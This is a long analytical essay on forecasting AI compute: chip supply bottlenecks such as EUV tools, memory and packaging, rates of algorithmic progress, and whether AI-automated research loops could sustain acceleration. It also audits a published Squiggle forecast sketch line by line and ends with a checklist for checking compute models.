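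Reallocating capacity from phones and PCs offers far more. If Enverus is right, 75% to 80% of EUV exposures in 2025 went to something other than AI. Dylan Patel argues that phones and PCs have no more capacity to give up, because Nvidia has become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, but the largest customer can still have a minority of the output. Enverus expects AI's share of exposures to reach only about 30% by 2030, with most of the growth coming from new tools. That looks low given a SemiAnalysis estimate, cited by the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, that Nvidia alone will have more than 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. Enverus's base case of 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030 is also barely above what Dylan Patel expects America to install in 2026.

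Dwarkesh Patel proposed using older deep-ultraviolet lines, which would have to expose the same layer several times to get fine patterns. His assumptions imply less than the additional 50 or 100 gigawatts he suggested these lines might supply. He assumed 150,000 wafers a month, or 1.8 million a year, which makes 33 gigawatts at 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. He also allowed for half as much computing per wafer, which reduces the total to the equivalent of about 16 gigawatts of Rubin chips, before any losses from moving data between more chips.

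ASML plans to raise its output of the most advanced deep-ultraviolet machines from about 130 in 2026 to around 220 in 2028. Chipmakers already need these machines for current production, since some 50 of the 70 layers on a 3-nanometre wafer don't use EUV. The processors would still need memory, and by Patel's figures the memory for 33 gigawatts takes about 45 EUV tools unless memory makers also go back to repeated patterning. They are now abandoning that method because a single EUV exposure costs less.

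## Adding algorithms and the feedback from AI to its own inputs

A cap on EUV tools limits how many chips the industry can make, but developers can also get more out of each chip by improving their algorithms. In symbols, if T is physical training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms:

effective compute = A × T

If T grows 5× a year and A grows 3×, effective compute grows 15×. If a chip shortage slowed T to 2.5×, effective compute would still grow 7.5×.

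The multiplier A doesn't change which physical factor limits chip output. If that factor is memory, doubling A doubles what developers get from their chips, but they still need more memory to get more chips. An algorithm moves the bottleneck only if it changes the mix of resources that a model needs. For example, mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each piece of text, so they do less arithmetic but still hold the whole network in memory.

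### How fast algorithms improve

The most widely used estimates of A's growth lie between 3× and 10× a year. Over four years, A would grow 81× at the low end and 10,000× at the high end. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others for the 3× estimate, which covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For the whole training process, they cite 3.5× from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and 10× from a 2026 article by Ho.

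The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, was equivalent to as much as 10× more pretraining compute. Spread over three years, that is a factor of 2.2 a year, enough to raise a rate of 3× a year to about 6.5×. A forecaster who extrapolates the higher rate assumes that another change of that size will occur every three years.

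Nobody observes A directly, so researchers estimate how much compute contributed to the improvement in models and attribute the rest to algorithms. Errors in measuring T therefore also cause errors in estimates of A, and data on training compute have been scarce since 2024. If effective compute grew 15× and a researcher thinks T grew 5× when it really grew 3×, they will estimate that A grew 3× instead of 5×.

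Small experiments give lower rates of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44×, or 1.9× a year. But the largest run used 10¹⁹ operations, 50 million times fewer than Grok 4's. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less in large models, which have more capacity to absorb worse data. They think the main benefit of model research was to make larger amounts of compute usable at all.

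If AI systems do the research, the compute needed to run a model also matters, because it determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can support. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites evidence that this compute has fallen by a factor of 3.2 a year for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. After pooling that figure with three estimates for training, Tadepalli uses a factor of 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

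### Gains that grow with scale

Multiplying A by T assumes that a new algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. Together they gave a gain of 7.9×, much less than the 21.7× expected from multiplying the separate gains. The changes included the switch from LSTMs (a leading design before 2017) to Transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models). Adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76×, compared with the 22,000× that Ho's 2024 paper had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

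Scale could explain most of this gap, because the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. It was about 8× at one level of performance and 29× at a harder one. Extrapolating to a 2023-sized run of 1.3 × 10²² operations gives a gain of 352× from switching to the Transformer. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by another 2.6. Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 3,360×, which leaves a gap of 6.5×.

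The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long. Few people have looked for the best way to train large LSTMs, and better settings would shrink the 352× figure. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

The annual rates are also closer than they first appear. Gundlach and colleagues compare their own 2.1× a year with 2.83× from Ho's paper, but 22,000× over the same eleven years is only 2.5× a year.

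As a hypothetical example of scale dependence, suppose algorithmic efficiency A doubles whenever physical compute T rises tenfold. A is then proportional to T^0.3 and effective compute to T^1.3, so a tenfold rise in T raises effective compute twentyfold. A forecaster who divides the twentyfold rise by the tenfold one will credit algorithms with a twofold gain, even though nobody invented a new algorithm. The network's arrow from physical to effective compute should have an elasticity of 1.3 instead of 1, and if a chip shortage stops T from growing, A stops growing too.

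The measured rate of progress even depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models seems to gain 63% in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at 2×.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, while doubling both raises it to 400. But they also give a reason why this dependence might not last. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because labs kept planning larger runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do.

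### Whether research itself needs the chips

An existing algorithm can relieve a chip shortage quickly. FlashAttention, for instance, makes training faster without changing the number of operations. Finding a new algorithm usually takes experiments, which need chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far researchers could make up for missing chips. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. They found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that labs can replace compute with staff, or staff with compute, quite easily.

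They then measured compute as the number of near-frontier experiments a lab's research chips could support, meaning runs the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labs need people and experiments in fixed proportions. The two results differ because an operation became cheaper while a full-size experiment became more expensive, as models grew faster than the price of an operation fell. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout, which looks like substitution if compute was getting cheaper, but not if experiments were getting more expensive relative to staff.

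If a lab had ten times as many researchers, human or AI, and no more chips, the increase in research effort would depend on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If the two start out equally important, research effort would rise 4.6-fold at an elasticity of 2.58, by 19% at 0.2, and not at all at zero.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every lab and year. In the second version they also control for training compute, so their figure for research compute cancels out and the estimate depends only on changes in staff numbers. They warn that this version could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much over time.

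In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, where experiments alone drive algorithmic progress, the growth rate of A is in the long run a fixed multiple of that of experimental compute:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to experiments, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A slowdown in chips therefore slows effective compute through both T and A.

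The forecast is for time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. If training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth rate halves the growth rate of time horizons. If their growth slowed from 5× a year to 2.5×, the rate at which chip sales have been growing, time horizons that had been doubling every seven months would instead double about every twelve.

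The paper applies this to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than the trend implies. The paper also checks the theory against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Within each family, the models differ in size but use the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with compute at nearly the same rate in both families, as the theory predicts, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

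Those dates already look too late. According to METR data that Tadepalli uses, time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the one-month milestone would arrive around the start of 2028, before the projected slowdown could delay it much. The faster growth is also hard to explain with the theory, because estimates of frontier training compute show steady growth of about 5× a year, with no matching acceleration.

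### When the loop sustains itself

If AI does part of the research, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds further algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating even if staff and chips stopped growing. They add up the effects of A on the yearly improvement in A:

direct effect + (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

The direct effect is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to past ones, holding AI capability fixed. It is usually below one, because the easiest ideas are found first.

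The threshold is one because A's percentage growth rises only if yearly improvements grow faster than A. If the sum is 0.8, doubling A multiplies yearly improvements by 2^0.8, or 1.74, so the percentage growth rate falls by 13%. At a sum of 1.2, the growth rate would rise by 15%.

To put numbers on the condition, they rearrange it as a product of three factors:

return to research × extra research effort per capability point × capability points per unit of log A > 1

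The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute is multiplied by 2.7 (one unit of natural log), or 4.5 points when it doubles. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself if each additional point raises research inputs by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

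The estimate of the actual effect starts from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The best public Claude model at the time, Opus 4.8, scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose effect on productivity in early 2025 was unclear and may have been zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56, a little over half the strength it would need.

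The threshold is very sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Threshold per capability point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7% |

At 10× a year, the 9% would already be enough. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than 3×. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs lowers the return to research and raises the threshold.

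The 9% could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues from the amount of code the engineers merge that the true gain is above 2×. A gain of exactly 2× would give 4% per point. Staff are also only one input to research. If they account for a third of it and chips for the rest, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises research effort by 59%, or 3% per point.

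But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the figure would be 17%, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining over the whole period, but poor evidence about late 2026.

The algorithms themselves can also bottleneck the loop. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of its original level, and no further improvement to that process can bring the total below 50%.

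Tadepalli uses a different test, which also holds chips and human staff fixed. AI has to take over new research tasks fast enough that humans don't hold up the remaining ones, and the compute it needs per task has to fall fast enough for the same chips to cover all its tasks. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, and the second is usually the weaker one. Uncertainty about the growth of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli doesn't treat 49% as a probability, and the model leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, which could only lower the figure.

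### Has progress already sped up?

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports OpenAI's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

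Loss depends on both A and T, so a loss that falls seven times as fast doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law, each doubling of effective compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so for the loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute must grow at least seven times as fast. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing 15× a year before the break, it would now have to grow at least 15⁷×, or about 170 million×, a year. If it had been growing only 1.5× a year, the new rate would be at least 17×, which is far easier to believe. The data therefore suggest that OpenAI's pretraining had fallen well behind the trend.

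The scores fit that reading. thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research to chips it already had. Such a jump needs no feedback from AI, and it would fade once OpenAI had caught up.

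The measurements also have problems. The test text is a small sample from OpenAI's own codebase, and GPT-4o splits text into units differently from GPT-4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a loss curve for Anthropic and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

That later stage may explain a separate acceleration at Anthropic. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that the capability index began rising about twice as fast for OpenAI's models in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and for Anthropic's in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic's may have come from adopting the same training method a year later.

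The best evidence is still private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Figures for the training compute of recent models would help most, because outsiders could then separate A from T.

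### Loops through chips and revenue

Better AI can also help design chips and build factories, and it earns revenue that pays for both. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates how many times output doubles when cumulative inputs double, both for software and for these physical loops, assuming AI has already automated the work. More than one doubling means acceleration. The rough estimates are about one for software, about four for chip technology, and somewhat more than one for chip production, in which robots build the factories. The paper gives these loops a 50%, 65% and 80% chance, respectively, of each sustaining acceleration on its own. These chances are also rough judgements, and they don't cover how long each doubling would take.

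*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one network. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research in every sector. Because several stocks grow at once, a single sum of elasticities is not enough, so the modeller puts them in a matrix. Each entry gives the percentage rise in yearly additions to one stock when that stock or another rises by one percent.

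| | Software up 1% | Hardware up 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Additions to software | +0.7% | +0.4% |
| Additions to hardware | +0.4% | +0.6% |

With these invented numbers, neither stock could sustain acceleration alone, since 0.7 and 0.6 are both below one. But if software rises by 1% and hardware by 0.88%, additions to software rise by 1.05% and additions to hardware by 0.93%. Each of these increases is about 1.05 times the percentage increase in the corresponding stock. This factor is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, and growth accelerates because it is above one. If each cross-effect were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the eigenvalue would be 0.95 and growth would slow.

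Davidson and colleagues report a simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, that reaches a singularity within six years. In a growth model, a singularity means that output becomes infinite at a finite date. The simulation assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. It doesn't forecast when software research will be fully automated.

Slow physical supply weakens the loops that run through hardware. When Cunningham and colleagues include revenue, they assume that one percent more output raises the amount of computing equipment added each year by one percent. But if the supply elasticity of chips is 0.5, one percent more spending buys only a third of a percent more chips. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the loops through compute purchases add 0.5, for a total of 1.1. At a supply elasticity of 0.5, the purchases add only 0.17 and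 the total falls to 0.77. The total would exceed one only if the elasticity were above 4.

A single lab can escape this effect by taking chips from others, but the labs can't all do so at once.

Lead times matter separately from prices. Extra revenue today pays for new factories whose chips start running in about three years, so the loop from revenue to new factories and back can repeat only about twice in six years. New power plants could take even longer. Some hardware gains come sooner, because existing factories can make better chip designs and AI might help them run their EUV tools for more of the day.

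A fixed delay also means that the chips available on any date would depend on orders placed about three years earlier, when output was still finite. Output therefore can't become infinite at a finite date if software research needs more hardware to sustain an acceleration, though it could keep accelerating. Construction times hardly matter if software research can sustain an acceleration on existing chips. Which case applies depends largely on how well AI researchers can make up for scarce experiments, for which Whitfill and Wu produced two estimates, 2.58 and roughly zero.

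## Checking a published model line by line

Anyone who can build a compute network can also check a published one. EA Crux Project's *Compute Forecast Model Sketch* is a useful example because it is short and includes its code. The project presents it only as a sketch of "what a quantitative compute forecasting model might look like", so its numbers are not a serious forecast. Its mistakes are worth studying because the checks that find them also work on larger models.

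### What the sketch contains

The sketch has a data file and a program. The data file gives six nodes, with ranges for future years.

| Node | 2024 | Median for 2027 | Median for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV tools made per year | 50 | 80 | 120 |
| Leading-edge wafers per month | 100,000 | 200,000 | none given |
| AI chips per year, in H100-equivalents | 2 million | 10 million | none given |
| Spending on AI compute per year | $100 billion | $300 billion | $800 billion |
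| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 8 | 50 |
| Effective compute | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Five arrows have elasticities. Factory capacity responds to EUV tools with an elasticity of 0.8, to the power grid with 0.3 and to "Taiwan stability" with −0.9. Spending responds to AI revenue with 0.9 and to company valuations with 0.7. The arrows into chip production have no elasticity, and no arrow leads into effective compute, the intended outcome.

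The file also describes four scenarios. In the base case (55% probability), effective compute reaches 5 × 10²⁶ in 2030. It reaches 2 × 10²⁷ in a boom (20%), 10²⁶ in an investment slump (20%), and 2 × 10²⁵ after a major supply shock (5%), such as a crisis in Taiwan.

The program uses Squiggle, a language for estimation in which a variable can hold a whole probability distribution instead of one number.

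### Tracing the 84 million chips

For 2024, the program multiplies 50 tools by 24,000 wafers per tool, 70% utilisation, 400 chips per wafer and a 25% share of capacity for AI:

50 × 24,000 × 0.7 × 400 × 0.25 = 84 million chips

The data file gives 2 million for the same year, 42 times fewer. That figure is also inconsistent with other numbers in the file. The file's 1.2 million wafers a year would yield 180 million chips under the assumptions in a note on one of its arrows, which are 500 chips per wafer and 30% of capacity for AI.

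The figure of 400 chips per wafer can't be right. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres and an H100 die covers 814, so at most 86 would fit even with no space lost at the edge. The usual formula, which allows for edge loss, gives about 60 whole dies. If 60% of them work and 97% of those survive packaging, the wafer yields about 35 chips. A wafer could hold 400 dies only if each were about 150 square millimetres, less than a fifth of the H100's size.

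With 35 chips per wafer, the program's total falls to 7.4 million, still almost four times the number in the file. The next step is to check the number of wafers. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 2.5 million leading-edge wafers in 2024, and the four big American designers used 7.1% of them.

| | The program | With sourced values for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 840,000 | 2.5 million |
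| Share used for AI | 25% | 7.1% |
| Wafers used for AI | 210,000 | 177,000 |
| Chips per wafer | 400 | 35 |
| AI chips | 84 million | 6.2 million |

The program's wafer total is a third of the correct figure and its AI share is 3.5 times the correct one. These errors almost cancel, so a check of only the number of AI wafers would miss them. They don't cancel in a forecast, because the program caps AI's share at 60%. The share could grow only 2.4-fold from the program's 25%, but more than eightfold from the correct 7.1%.

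The rest of the difference comes from the 2 million, which is too low. The file attributes that number to Nvidia's revenue, so the same method can test it. Nvidia earned $102 billion from AI computing in the year to January 2025, according to Epoch AI. About $11 billion of that came from Blackwell chips, 13% from H20s, and a few percent from software and cloud services, which leaves roughly $76 billion for H100s and H200s. At an average price of $28,000, that is about 2.7 million chips, not counting Nvidia's other chips or those of other companies.

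The whole industry probably added 4 to 5 million H100-equivalents in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the stock at the end of 2025 was 16 million counting chips running, or 20 million counting chips sold. Two-thirds of that stock was added in 2025, and that year's additions were 2.7 times those of 2024.

The wafer calculation gives a higher number, 6.2 million, partly because it counts chips rather than computing power. Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024, and each one uses as much silicon as an H100 but has far less computing power. Another reason is that some wafers finished in late 2024 went into chips sold in 2025.

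### Faults in the structure

Better numbers alone would not fix the program. It treats the EUV tools that ASML ships in a year as the only ones making chips, although about 280 were already in place at the start of 2025. The mistake doesn't show in the base year because 50 tools making 2,000 wafers a month each produce exactly the 100,000 wafers in the data file.

The mistake makes capacity grow too slowly. The program raises shipments by 8% a year, so wafer capacity grows 1.6-fold from 2024 to 2030. Adding the same shipments to a stock of 280 tools would give 676 by the end of 2030, or 2.4 times as many. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes about 700 installed machines by 2031, while the program would use 86, its shipments for that year.

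With 280 in place of 50, the formula gives 4.7 million wafers for 2024, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate. Many of the tools print memory chips, so the modeller also has to lower the number of logic wafers per tool to about 8,900 a year.

The program calculates the stock of chips separately, by adding up output over a range of years. According to a comment, each chip lasts three years, but if the range includes its final year, the program adds up four years of output. If the range excludes that year, the stock in 2024 is zero. Either way, the program leaves out every chip made before 2024. With the final year included, the stock grows 2.5-fold in 2025. Together with better algorithms, this raises effective compute tenfold in one year, while the same rise takes three years in the data file.

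None of the elasticities appears in the program. It makes capacity proportional to tool shipments, an elasticity of 1 instead of 0.8, and the power grid has no effect. The 0.8 might be reasonable for the stock of installed tools, but the file's unit is tools per year. ASML delivered 48 tools in 2025, about 15% of the stock at the end of that year, so 1% more deliveries would have raised year-end capacity by about 0.15%.

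The spending elasticities may also count one effect twice. Higher revenue tends to raise a company's valuation, and the file doesn't specify whether the revenue elasticity of 0.9 already includes that effect. If revenue and valuations both rise by 10%, spending rises by 16% or 17% under the two elasticities combined.

Spending itself has no effect on the forecast, because the program calculates a figure for 2024 ($90 billion) and then never uses it. Setting AI revenue to zero would leave every forecast of computing power unchanged, so the program cannot run the slump scenario, in which spending falls by half. Yet the sketch lists revenue and investment among the main uncertainties and estimates that they could change compute in 2030 by a factor of two to five.

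Connecting this node would have exposed the error in the chip count. At $28,000 each, 84 million chips would have cost $2.4 trillion, while $90 billion buys 3.2 million. A modeller could fix this with one line that takes the smaller of the number of chips factories can make and the number buyers can afford.

The arrow from "Taiwan stability" has the wrong sign. With an elasticity of −0.9, a 10% rise in stability would cut factory capacity by about 9%. Renaming the node "Taiwan disruption" would fix the sign, but an elasticity is a poor way to represent an event that either happens or doesn't.

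The program does treat a crisis as an event, but its numbers differ from the file's. It puts the probability at 12% by 2030, while the supply-shock scenario has 5%. A comment gives the loss of capacity as 20% to 80%, but the distribution, beta(2, 8), has an average of 20%. More than half of its draws are below 20%, and only 2% are above 50%, whereas the scenario assumes a loss of 50% to 70%. The program also draws each year separately, so a factory lost in 2027 can be operating again in 2028.

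This part probably wouldn't run anyway. According to Squiggle's *Dist* page, the function that draws the event returns a distribution, but the program passes it to an "if", which needs a plain true or false. Multiplying capacity by (1 − event × loss) would apply the loss without an "if".

### Two rates of algorithmic progress

The program models the yearly gain from algorithms as lognormal(1.4, 0.5). In Squiggle, the 1.4 is the average of the growth factor's natural logarithm, not the growth factor itself, so the median gain is e^1.4, or 4.06× a year. Over the six years to 2030, that compounds to e^8.4, or about 4,400×.

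The data file has a median of 50×, which is only 1.9× a year. The ranges barely overlap.

| Algorithmic gain by 2030 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data file | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Program | 95 | 4,400 | 208,000 |
| Program, with a new draw each year | 930 | 4,400 | 21,000 |

The program's median is closer to the published estimates, since even 3× a year would give 729× by 2030. According to the file, progress may slow, but its median requires progress to drop immediately from the historical rate of 4× a year to 2×.

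The program's range is so wide because it draws one growth rate and applies it to all six years. With a new draw each year, good and bad years would offset each other and the range would be narrower. Actual growth probably falls between these two cases, because the pace varies from year to year but a productive period can also last. The choice matters even more when reporting the mean, which is about 400,000× with a single draw, ninety times the median.

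The file's growth figures are also inconsistent with each other. Its median effective compute grows 100-fold by 2030 and its median algorithmic efficiency 50-fold, which leaves a factor of two for physical compute over six years. But the file has chip output growing fivefold by 2027 alone. The discrepancy is larger in the boom scenario, where algorithms keep improving 4× a year, or about 4,100× by 2030, but effective compute grows only 400-fold. Physical compute would have to fall by a factor of ten to match those figures.

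### The unit of the headline figure

The file gives effective compute in January 2024 as 5 × 10²⁴ "FLOP/s (peak training)", meaning operations per second. The program uses 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100, which is the chip's peak for 8-bit numbers. At that speed, the file's figure for effective compute would require 2.5 billion H100s.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at just over 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 3 × 10²² operations per second. The headline figure is about 170 times larger and refers to a date two years earlier. A single training site is even further below the headline figure, since the largest data centre in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, or 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

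The 5 × 10²⁴ figure is most likely the *total* number of operations in a training run. A site with 100,000 H100s could do that many in about two days, at 30% of their 16-bit peak. Even as a total, the figure looks low. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Projecting back from Grok 4 at Epoch AI's trend of 5× growth a year gives about 4.5 × 10²⁵ for January 2024, nine times the file's value.

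The program doesn't reproduce the headline in either unit. For 2024, it gives 8.4 × 10²² operations per second. To estimate the largest training run, it multiplies a tenth of that by the seconds in a year and gets 2.6 × 10²⁹ operations, about 500 times as many as it took to train Grok 4. The chip count explains part of the excess. The program also assumes that every chip runs at its 8-bit peak all year and that one training run gets 5% of the world's chips.

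### What the repairs change

The corrected count of 6.2 million still depends on AI's share of wafers, which is a market outcome and not a physical limit. To predict output, the model also needs packaging and memory, but the sketch includes neither. Unlike Stanford's teaching calculator, it also never takes a minimum.

The table shows how many chips the world's 2024 supply of each component could have made if every AI chip had been an H100. It assumes 35 chips per logic wafer, 30 packages per packaging wafer, memory at $15 per gigabyte and a packaging yield of 97%.

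| Component | World supply in 2024 | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 2.5 million | 87 million chips |
| Memory | $18.4 billion | 15 million chips |
| Packaging wafers | 350,000 | 10 million chips |

Packaging has the smallest capacity, which agrees with the shortage that Epoch AI found in late 2024. Real output was lower than 10 million, partly because some AI chips need larger packages than the H100. The logic figure is the number of chips the factories could have made if they had printed only AI processors and packaging had been unlimited. It is close to the program's 84 million by coincidence.

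Europe 2031 accounts for the same problem. It calculates that EUV tools could in theory make 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 to 2031, but it expects the world's supply to reach only about 370 gigawatts. It notes that other parts of the supply chain will keep output well below the EUV limit.

The training-run figure can also be corrected. It becomes 2 × 10²⁶ operations if 4.5 million H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, average 25% of that peak, and if 0.6% of a year's computing (roughly OpenAI's share) goes to final training runs. The trend through Grok 4 gives almost the same number for January 2025. The match is this close partly by luck, because the 0.6% is only a rough estimate.

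Correcting the number of chips per wafer lowers every year's output by the same factor, so it doesn't change the growth rate. In the program, the computing power of a year's chips grows about 1.5× a year: 8% from more tools, 12% at first from a larger AI share, and 25% from better chips. Epoch AI measures growth of 2.5× a year since 2024. By 2030, computing power would grow about 240-fold at that rate, compared with about 10-fold in the program.

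The file's forecast of chip output is already out of date. It gives a median of 10 million H100-equivalents for 2027 and a 90th percentile of 20 million. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total for the companies it includes. Together, those companies shipped 4.5 million that quarter, a rate of 18 million a year. The forecast for EUV tools is much better, with a median of 80 for 2027 compared with ASML's plan of about 85. The program uses 8% growth and gives only 63.

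Pasting a better chip forecast, measured in H100-equivalents, into the program would introduce another error. The program assumes that each chip performs 25% more operations every year, but an H100-equivalent is a fixed amount of computing power. Applying the yearly improvement to this forecast would overstate the computing power of chips made in 2030 by a factor of 3.8.

### A checklist for any compute model

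1. Write the unit and date beside every number, then carry the units through to the outcome. Operations per second become a training total only after multiplying by a number of seconds.
2. Work out the base year by hand and compare it with an outside estimate. Do the same for the steps in between, in case two errors cancel.
3. Test each conversion against a physical limit, such as the area of a wafer or the power a site can draw.
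4. For every machine or chip count, find out whether it means the number installed or the number added that year.
5. Change each input in turn and watch the outcome. If nothing happens, look in the code to see whether the factor has slack or has no connection to the result.
6. Look for necessary inputs that have no node, and check that the model takes a minimum where one input can't replace another.
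7. Raise each factor and ask whether the outcome moves in a sensible direction. This catches reversed signs.
8. Compare growth rates with measured ones separately from levels, and check that the forecasts for the parts multiply to roughly the forecast for the whole.
9. Find out whether the model draws uncertain growth rates once or every year, and compare its full range with any published table.
10. Follow each number to a specific document. "Epoch AI", the sketch's only source for its headline figure, is not enough to show what the number originally measured.

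## Where constraints have bound since 2023 and where forecasts place the next ones

A model can pass all of these checks and still be wrong about which constraint comes next, so forecasters also have to compare its predictions with events. Since 2023, the tightest constraint in the AI chip supply chain has shifted from packaging to memory, and in 2026 logic wafers and factory tools also ran short. The evidence is best for the early shifts because Epoch AI's estimates of component use stop at the end of 2025.

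| Constraint | When it was tight | Best evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 2023 to early 2025, easing since | Four designers used 98% to 99% of TSMC's capacity around the start of 2025 | Measured share |
| Power and finished buildings | 2025, at some companies | Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in | A company's word |
| HBM | From 2025 | Four designers bought about 90% of the year's supply, and all three makers had sold out | Measured share, companies' word |
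| 3-nanometre logic | 2026 | AI was due to take just under 60% of TSMC's output | An analyst's model, a company's word |
| Factory tools | Late 2026 | TSMC blamed its toolmakers | A company's word, older backlog figures |
| Glass cloth for substrates | 2026, perhaps into 2027 | Trade reports of a shortage | Second-hand reports |

### Packaging and memory up to 2025

Epoch AI notes that logic wafers, packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since 2023, so the bottleneck at any date was whichever was scarcest. The main sign of a packaging shortage in 2023, before the quarterly estimates begin, is that Nvidia's almost finished wafers were waiting at TSMC to be packaged.

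TSMC relieved that shortage by expanding faster than it had announced. In 2024 it planned to raise packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, according to Epoch AI. Starting from about 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, that growth would have brought capacity to 87,000 by the end of 2026. TrendForce expects 120,000 to 140,000, according to techsoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*.

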